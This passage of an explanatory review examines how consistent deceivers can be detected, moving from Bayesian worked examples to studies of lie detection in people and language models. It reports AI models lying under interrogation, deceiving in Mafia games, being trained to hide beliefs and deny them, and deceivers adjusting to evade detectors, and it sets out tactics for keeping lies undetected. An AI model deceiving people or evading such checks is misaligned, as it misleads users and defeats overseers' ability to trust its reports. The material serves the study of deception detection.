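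In the top row, the probability that a speaker is lying and passes is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the probability that a speaker is honest and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The probability that a speaker who passes is lying is therefore 0.06 / 0.82, or about 0.07. In the bottom row the likelihood ratio is 1, so the result should not affect Pratt's suspicion. Honest people also forget and misremember. If 85 per cent of them passed and 95 per cent of liars did, a pass would raise his suspicion slightly, from 0.2 to 0.22.

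Pratt cannot safely use carelessly told lies to estimate how often liars pass. The speaker in Mouth of Truth plans for plausibility and safety, the properties that help a story pass such a test. Suppose that a false story invented at random passes 30 per cent of the time, that each new story has a separate chance of passing, and that Jones can tell in advance which ones would pass. If she thinks of nine stories, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 0.96, so the test would catch her only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for stories chosen at random.

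Real liars will vary in how often they pass. If half of them pass 30 per cent of the time and the other, more careful half pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers Pratt's suspicion to 0.14, so the test still has some value. But three quarters of the liars who pass are careful ones, so passing a second test of the same kind will lower his suspicion less than passing the first did.

### Where the argument can fail

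Thagard's method also compares motives, and Li and Santos compare a speaker's statements with her earlier ones, so either might catch Jones even when her story is perfectly coherent. Motive adds little, however, if honest and dishonest speakers have the same one. A car dealer, for example, wants to sell the good car as well as the bad one. Comparison with earlier statements requires a record of honest ones on related subjects, which Pratt might have for a colleague but not for a stranger.

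Jones may also predict the score wrongly because her model of Pratt is wrong, as it was when she did not allow for the awning. But she only needs to know whether a particular story will pass, and she can tell him a harmless part of it and watch his reaction before telling the rest.

Private evidence is harder for her to deal with because she cannot prepare for something she doesn't know he has. Suppose Pratt secretly knows the truth about one in five of the points she might lie about. He then has a 20 per cent chance of catching a single lie, and a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one of five lies on unrelated points. He can use this knowledge by asking questions he already knows the answers to, without revealing which ones they are. Her best response is to answer everything truthfully except the one question that matters, so private evidence does more to limit the number of lies she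 tells than to protect him from any one of them.

Sometimes no false story fits as well as the truth. If Pratt has a rain gauge on the terrace and it is full, the hosing story explains the wet floor but not the gauge. Evidence may also arrive later, such as a weather report that evening. But Jones wants Pratt to stay indoors only until the cushions dry, so a story he believes until four o'clock is good enough, though fear of what he will do if he finds out at five might deter her from lying.

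Unexpected questions make it harder for Jones to find a suitable story. If Pratt asks where she left the hose, or why the flowerpots are dry underneath, she has to invent an answer on the spot. The accuser in Li and Santos's simulation failed to adjust two details that she had not considered relevant, and questions about such details would expose the mistake. Jones has two good replies. She can say that she did not notice, as an honest person often would. Or she can suppose that she did use the hose and give the most likely answer that follows, which is how Li and Santos's program constructs the lie.

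A long story gives a liar more to remember. Li and Santos cite research from 1985 in which lying took more mental effort than telling the truth. As a hypothetical example, an honest speaker might have a 1 per cent chance of contradicting herself with each answer, and a liar a 5 per cent chance.

| Answers without a contradiction | Honest speakers who manage this | Liars who manage this | Suspicion afterwards |
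|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.03 |

One consistent answer is almost no evidence of honesty, but 50 are good evidence. Pratt still cannot treat a single contradiction as proof of a lie, because 39 per cent of honest speakers will contradict themselves at least once in 50 answers. The test also depends on the assumption that honest speakers contradict themselves in 1 per cent of answers and deceivers in 5 per cent. A program that stores every claim it has made and checks each new one against them may contradict itself no more often than an honest person does, in which case 50 consistent answers would leave Pratt's suspicion at 0.2 or raise it.

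Jones can also keep her story short, since each detail she adds is another thing Pratt might be able to check. If she tells him five false details, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of getting past him, the whole story goes undetected only 59 per cent of the time. This is another reason for a deceiver to prefer a true remark with a convenient omission.

### When agreement between sources counts

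If one speaker's consistency proves little, Pratt can ask someone else. Philosophers have studied how much this helps because the question bears on coherentism, the view that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, one question that interests coherentists is how anyone can gain knowledge if sources such as the senses and testimony are unreliable. One possible answer is that unreliable sources are worth believing when they agree.

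*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* considers a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Before anyone testifies, the probability that he did it is 0.1. Suppose two witnesses then name Smith, and each had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of knowing who did it and would otherwise name one of the ten at random.

| How the witnesses are connected | Probability that Smith did it |
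|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.58 |
| One just repeats what the other said | 0.28 |
| They are independent, but neither knows anything | 0.10 |
| They are probably independent, but there is a 5% chance that someone paid both to name Smith | 0.20 |

One of these witnesses alone would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.28. Two independent witnesses raise it to 0.58, even though each is usually guessing, because two guessers will rarely both choose Smith. If one witness copied the other, their agreement was certain and adds no evidence.

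Two witnesses are independent if, once the truth is fixed, learning what one said does not change the probability of what the other will say. Honest witnesses can fail this condition too. If Jones and Carter both read last week's notice and say "Room 4", they agree because they share a source, and Pratt has in effect received the same information twice.

Witnesses must be independent for their agreement to make a story more probable, but independence is not enough. In the row where neither witness knows anything, they agree without having influenced each other, and the probability stays at 0.1. Erik Olsson, who wrote *Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that agreement between reports can add credibility only if each report already has some of its own. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that even when witnesses are independent and all partly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees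 that the more coherent of two stories is also the more probable.

In the bottom row of the table, which matters most for deception, a 5 per cent suspicion of bribery reduces the probability that Smith did it from 0.58 to 0.20. Bribed witnesses would certainly agree on Smith, while independent ones would agree on him less than 2 per cent of the time, so their agreement raises the probability of bribery from 5 to 79 per cent. The inspectors in Pilditch and colleagues' mob experiment posed a similar problem because they were either both honest or both corrupt.

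This also explains why Jones's consistency is such weak evidence that she is telling the truth. Her statements all depend on what she wants Pratt to believe, so if she has settled on a lie, she will make them all agree. If Pratt wants Carter to confirm her story, he first needs to know how Carter learned it. Jones may have told Carter that she hosed the terrace, and Carter may sincerely pass this on. His honesty then doesn't protect Pratt, because he is repeating her lie. Carter can help confirm the story only if he saw the terrace himself or has another source that Jones did not supply.

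### Noticing a deceiver that the recipient cannot model

Pratt may have nobody else to ask, and Jones may reason about him more deeply than he can reason about her. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipient in this position a way to notice that something is wrong. It builds on the IPOMDP, a standard framework in which an agent keeps probabilities for what kind of agent it faces, including what that agent believes. The agent can represent only agents whose models of others are shallower than its own, so it cannot understand a deceiver with deeper models. It can still notice behaviour that none of its own models predicts.

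Their main test is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round the speaker receives one unit of money and offers the recipient a share, in steps of a tenth. If the recipient accepts, they divide the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The recipient knows of three kinds of speaker. One makes random offers, one wants to keep at least 0.1 of the money, and one wants to keep at least 0.5. The recipient can get better offers from the two selfish kinds by refusing low ones. Refusing cannot improve a random speaker's offers, so the recipient accepts them all.

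A deceiver who can simulate this recipient pretends to make offers at random. It begins with a fairly high offer, which a selfish speaker would be very unlikely to make, and then offers much less. The recipient never corrects its mistake, because a random speaker is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, however low. On average, the deceiver keeps between 40 and 70 per cent more than the recipient expects. Every offer fits the pretence, so the deceiver is consistent, though it deceives through its actions instead of its words.

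Alon and colleagues add two tests that ask whether the whole sequence looks as it should:

- **Typical behaviour.** The recipient simulates 200 sequences from each kind of speaker and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences compress more. If the real sequence compresses unusually well or badly, it probably did not come from that kind of speaker.
- **Expected reward.** The recipient compares its total winnings with the totals in simulated games. If the real total lies outside the usual range, it rules out that kind of speaker.

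In a simple example that is not from the paper, a speaker offers 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times, and the recipient always accepts. A random speaker would be as likely to produce this sequence as any other, so the recipient would find nothing odd using its ordinary calculation. But the recipient has won only 1.6, which is four standard deviations below the average of 6 that 12 random offers would bring. The long run of identical offers would also compress much better than a typical random sequence.

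The recipient permanently rules out any kind of speaker that fails either test. Once it has ruled out every kind, it stops trying to work out what the speaker is and refuses every remaining offer. The refusal hurts both players, but it is meant to deter deception, because a deceiver clever enough to simulate the recipient can predict the refusal and has a reason to avoid it. Pratt's equivalent would be to stop acting on anything Jones says, even if that meant missing some true and useful information.

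One moderate setting of the two tests cut the ratio of the deceiver's winnings to the recipient's by more than 40 per cent. The deceiver still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and include some generous ones. The best settings doubled the recipient's earnings against the less demanding deceiver, from a baseline of 0.1 per round. Against the more demanding deceiver, most settings left the recipient below that baseline because the recipient soon began refusing everything, though the deceiver also lost heavily.

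Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game. A player who bluffs about which of two payoff tables is in force can exploit a simple opponent, but an opponent with deeper models detects the bluff and exploits the bluffer. When the bluffer had the new mechanism, it detected that its opponent was not behaving as expected and switched to the choice with the best guaranteed result. Both players then scored zero. The bluffer could not use the reward test because the game reveals winnings only at the end, so it had to rely on whether its opponent's behaviour was typical.

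The tests often flag an innocent speaker. The probability of wrongly rejecting a truly random speaker was below 0.5 at the most lenient setting and close to 1 at the strictest. Even lenient settings reduced the recipient's average winnings with a random speaker from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. No single setting was best against every speaker. A flag also means only that the speaker does not match the recipient's models. The recipient's model may be poor, or the speaker may have made a mistake or be unexpectedly generous, since winnings above the normal range also fail the reward test.

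Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the tests work, so it can calculate what it can do without being caught. They describe its adjustments as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. They acknowledge that the tests would miss a perfect imitation. In the bargaining game, perfect imitation would gain the deceiver little, because it would have to offer half the money on average, and the recipient can count its losses as they happen. But Jones can behave exactly like an honest colleague for years and lie once about the rain, and Pratt has no such count to check against his expectations until he finds the cushions.

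## Evidence on how well people and programs detect fluent deceivers

Pratt used made-up pass rates to weigh Jones's consistency, but experiments with people and with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have measured actual rates. Few of these experiments test a consistent deceiver in the full sense, because the experimenter has usually told the speaker to deceive, the speaker seldom knows how the detector works, and the detector seldom has independent facts.

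### People judging strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. Researchers arranged for people to lie or tell the truth, and about half of the statements were lies. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

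The judges recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. Suppose that Pratt judges as well as they did, and that his suspicion of Jones starts at 0.2:

| Pratt's verdict | How often he gives it to a lie | How often he gives it to a truth | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is lying" | 47% | 39% | 0.23 |
| "She is honest" | 53% | 61% | 0.18 |

Bond and DePaulo nevertheless call this ability nontrivial, because the average judge beat guessing by about 0.4 of a standard deviation of judges' scores. That is a respectable effect in social psychology, but it is large only because judges differ so little from one another, and it does not make a single verdict more useful to Pratt. Experience does not seem to help either, since police officers and detectives do no better than students.

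Judges may do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because few good signs exist. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares these explanations and reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A fluent speaker therefore has an advantage whether or not she is honest. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, which can make an honest speaker with a lot at stake look like a liar. But correcting these habits would achieve little if even the most reliable behavioural cues are only weakly related to lying, as *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* concludes from earlier research.

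### Consistency across interviews

Both the public and professionals treat inconsistency as a sign of deceit. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review, distinguishes consistency within one statement, between one person's statements, and between members of a group. Every group study it covers that used consistency as a cue interviewed the members separately. Separate interviews keep members from adjusting their answers to one another, but those who agreed on a story beforehand can still give matching answers, as bribed witnesses do.

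Repeating an interview does not necessarily expose a liar. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that liars in earlier studies were no less consistent across interviews than honest people. These liars, who had been instructed to lie, presumably expected consistency to count and made a point of repeating what they had said before.

Honest people, on the other hand, change their accounts for innocent reasons. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes a study by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice, with different prompts for their memory each time:

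| Detail | How often it was accurate |
|---|---|
| Given both times | 95% |
| Given the first time and then left out | 93% |
| Given only the second time | 87% |
| Contradicted the second time | 49% |

A coherence check that flagged every change as suspicious would thus penalise many accurate memories. Contradictions are a much better sign that something is wrong, but there were few, and here they came from faulty memory.

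Masip and colleagues designed an interview to defeat liars' strategy of repeating themselves. Participants, some of whom had committed a mock crime, had to convince an interviewer that they had been doing several innocent things. The interviewer asked about both central and peripheral details of the alibi and pressed for quick replies. A week later, the participants had to answer again without warning. Liars who do not expect a second interview have less reason to memorise their answers to the first. *Learning to Detect Deception* describes drawing out inconsistencies in this way as promising. The method depends on the liar not having prepared for it, but it requires no outside facts because it compares the liar's statements only with one another.

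Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019), in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*, asked people to judge speakers who either described performing an action or denied it, and who had told the lie once or three times. The judges generally had trouble telling lies from truths, and their accuracy depended on both the type of statement and the amount of practice.

An interviewer who withholds evidence can test a suspect's story against it instead of relying on the story's coherence. If he knows that her car was near the scene, he can ask where it was before revealing what he knows. If she is guilty and denies being there, she contradicts the evidence, even if her story is otherwise perfect. Pratt could use the same kind of private evidence against Jones.

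### Two chatbots under interrogation

People are often less fluent when they lie, but a language model writes fluently whether or not what it says is true. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player questions two chatbots suspected of the same offence, such as sending an abusive email from a festival's account. Both run on GPT-4.1. One is told to answer truthfully, while the other may lie whenever that seems useful. Each is also told to persuade the player to shut down the other. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot has access to the other's answers.

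Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games and identified the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6 per cent. This is probably better than guessing, but not by much. Asking more questions did not reliably help, nor did the players' favourite strategies:

| What the player did at least once | Share of games | Correct when they did | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
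| Accused a chatbot directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact in the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

Neither difference is quite large enough to rule out chance. Still, questions about facts might fail because both chatbots had equal access to the shared facts of the case, and the players had no other facts to check the answers against.

The deceptive chatbot did give itself away in its style:

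| | Truthful chatbot | Deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers containing a hedge such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on these markers and on the use of ellipses. It identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6 per cent of games it had not been trained on. The strongest predictor was which chatbot asked the player more questions, followed by which one hedged more. Always choosing the chatbot that used fewer words would have been right 60.8 per cent of the time, still better than the players.

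The classifier, however, had learned from hundreds of games with the answers attached, whereas a visitor might play only once. Both the classifier and the players could also compare the liar with an honest counterpart on the same case, which Pratt cannot do. If he spoke to only one of these chatbots and began with a suspicion of 0.2, a single hedged answer would raise it to 0.31, and an answer without a hedge would lower it to 0.17.

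A more careful deceiver would probably not show these cues. They concern how the chatbot answers, so the same false story told in the truthful chatbot's manner would not contain them. The deceptive chatbot was trying to convince a human detective and had no reason to disguise its use of question marks. The cues may also be specific to this model, to Italian, or to these three cases. Players were right only 46.7 per cent of the time in the hardest case, where the deceptive chatbot had to maintain a false identity, though the three cases did not differ significantly.

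### Mafia with language models

Deceivers have a stronger reason to plan in hidden-role games, because they know the other players are looking for them. The 2013 Werewolf study gave its players a few fixed rules about suspicion. In newer studies, language models play the same game, under the name Mafia, in ordinary conversation.

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all ten parts, two of them mafiosi. A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, then read each transcript, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 games between people. The table shows how often at least one suspect really was a mafioso:

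| Transcript up to the end of | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All days together | 52% | 59% |
| Guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do, but the evidence for this is weak. A gap of about six percentage points could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, and the combined figures count the same game up to four times. The models also wrote far more, about 29,500 words per game on the published averages compared with about 430 for the people, so their games may have been harder for the detector to classify for reasons unrelated to deception. In both sets of results, though, a detector with no independent facts did better than chance and improved as it was given more of the conversation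 and voting.

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game Mafia to one decision. A mafioso kills one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. These two and the surviving villager then talk for two rounds and vote. The villager's only evidence about who the mafioso is comes from what the other two say.

Ten language models took the three roles in 14,000 games. Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts how often the mafioso wins. If p is the probability of a win, then

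log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. Suppose that d exceeds m by 1. The mafioso wins 27 per cent of the time if v is 1, 5 per cent if v is 3, and half the time if v is 0, because such a villager is effectively voting at random. When Costa and Vicente fitted the formula to some combinations of models and tested it on others, its error was 76.6 per cent lower than that of a constant prediction of one half.

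As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6 per cent, although Claude Sonnet 4 was the larger and generally more capable model. In one game, the detective, Diana, announces that she has investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Bob calls her claim suspiciously convenient but never claims to be the detective himself. The detective always survives the night in this version, so a villager who knew that could work out that Diana was telling the truth. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, writes that it is leaning towards believing her and then votes against her.

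A liar's success therefore depends partly on how well an informed witness speaks and on whether the recipient draws the right conclusion. Speaking order also mattered, even though it was random and unrelated to who was honest. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last.

### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Mafia scores a deceiver by whether others catch it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead score a speaker by how far it moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. This measure resembles impact in Mouth of Truth, but it compares the listener's beliefs with the facts rather than with the speaker's target.

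In one of the four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another language model, which knows the house's true features, estimates what the buyer believes about each one. The belief misalignment score is the buyer's total error at the end minus the total error at the start, divided by the number of things the seller said.

In an invented example, a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller claims there is a garage and the buyer's probability for it rises to 0.9, the total error becomes 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the score for this statement is 0.4.

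Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speakers were in 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.672 for a count of deceptive statements and 0.609 for a count of false ones. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction had a correlation of 0.738. With only 60 dialogues, the difference between this measure and belief misalignment may be due to chance.

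The measure's formula can produce misleading scores. If the seller also mentions the garden truthfully, and the buyer's probability for it rises to 0.9, the buyer's error about the garden falls by 0.4, which cancels out the error added by the lie. Silence about the missing garage scores zero, although telling the buyer would have corrected the error. Jones's silence about the wet floor raises the same problem. An honest mistake by the seller would score the same as a lie.

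Unlike the players in most of these experiments, some of the speakers had no instructions to deceive, only a goal such as getting the buyer to come to the showing. The judging model classed about 26 per cent of their statements as deceptive. Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably reduce deception. After such training, one large Llama model's belief misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 when it gave nutrition advice.

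These scores come from a measure that is negative when a listener ends up closer to the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores are not percentages of deception. If the conversion is linear over the full range, 0.5 means no net change, and the average of 0.41 for models not instructed to deceive means that listeners ended up slightly closer to the truth.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model to avoid misleading buyers, using belief misalignment as a penalty. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, but its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Because the same measure was both the penalty and the test, the model may have learned partly how to get low scores from the judge.

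None of this gives Pratt a way to detect deception, because the judging model has access to the true facts about the house. If Pratt had those facts, he would not need to wonder about Jones.

### When is a labelled lie really a lie?

Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a statement as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, as Pratt does with Jones.

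Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which a label can be wrong:

- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything, much as an opossum plays dead by instinct.
- **The model may be playing a part.** In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach and must answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if writing fiction.
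- **The instructions may change what the model believes.** When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may then have been sincere.

All three problems affect the experiments with games. The deceptive chatbot in *RogueAI* had permission to lie but could also tell the truth, yet the analysis of its style labels all its answers as deceptive. Kao and colleagues define everything a mafioso says as a lie. These labels are adequate for testing whether a detector can identify a player's role, but the player may only be following the rules of a game.

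Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still need to know its beliefs. They could rely on its chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before answering. The labels would be clearer, but a model that deceived without writing down its plan would be counted as honest. Researchers could also train false beliefs into a model, watch for deception in ordinary use, or hope that a detector that works on simple lies will also work on strategic ones.

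Deception is also harder to detect in a model when its speech and actions are not clearly separate. If Jones tells Pratt that the floor is dry but then puts on her boots to cross it, her behaviour shows that she believes it is wet. When a model only converses, an observer has no other behaviour to compare with its statements. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that take actions, such as writing and running software.

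### Detectors tested on verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build examples that would meet this objection in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or habits. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it says that it has no information, but its chain of thought states that it knows and should deny it. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the belief, then checked whether the belief affected new tasks. Across the male and female versions, the belief did so in 60 per cent of cases for one underlying model and 78 per cent for another.

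They compared these trained liars with models that had merely received an instruction to lie about trivia. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| What the detector examines | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Its internal activity as it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
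| Its inclination to say yes or no to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors can inspect the speaker's internal workings, which Pratt cannot do with Jones. Even so, the detectors that did best on instructed lies were almost useless on trained ones. A fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favored this detector.

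Small technical errors can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier study reported that a detector based on internal activity caught at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

Asking follow-up questions is the method most like an ordinary interrogation, and researchers are now building larger collections of such questions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 13 categories, including direct questions about honesty, consistency checks, and questions that commit the model to the implications of its answer. About half the questions are specific to the conversation, and some come only after a few unrelated exchanges. However, a third of the answers are template text, so they don't show how a model would defend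 its own story.

In Cooney and colleagues' trivia test, half of the instructions to lie also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. But nobody trained the models to evade the detectors, which Cooney and colleagues consider an important next step. They also point out a circularity in their method, since researchers must establish what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, and doing so is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed, and their examples would not include a deceiver that never revealed its beliefs in any setting.
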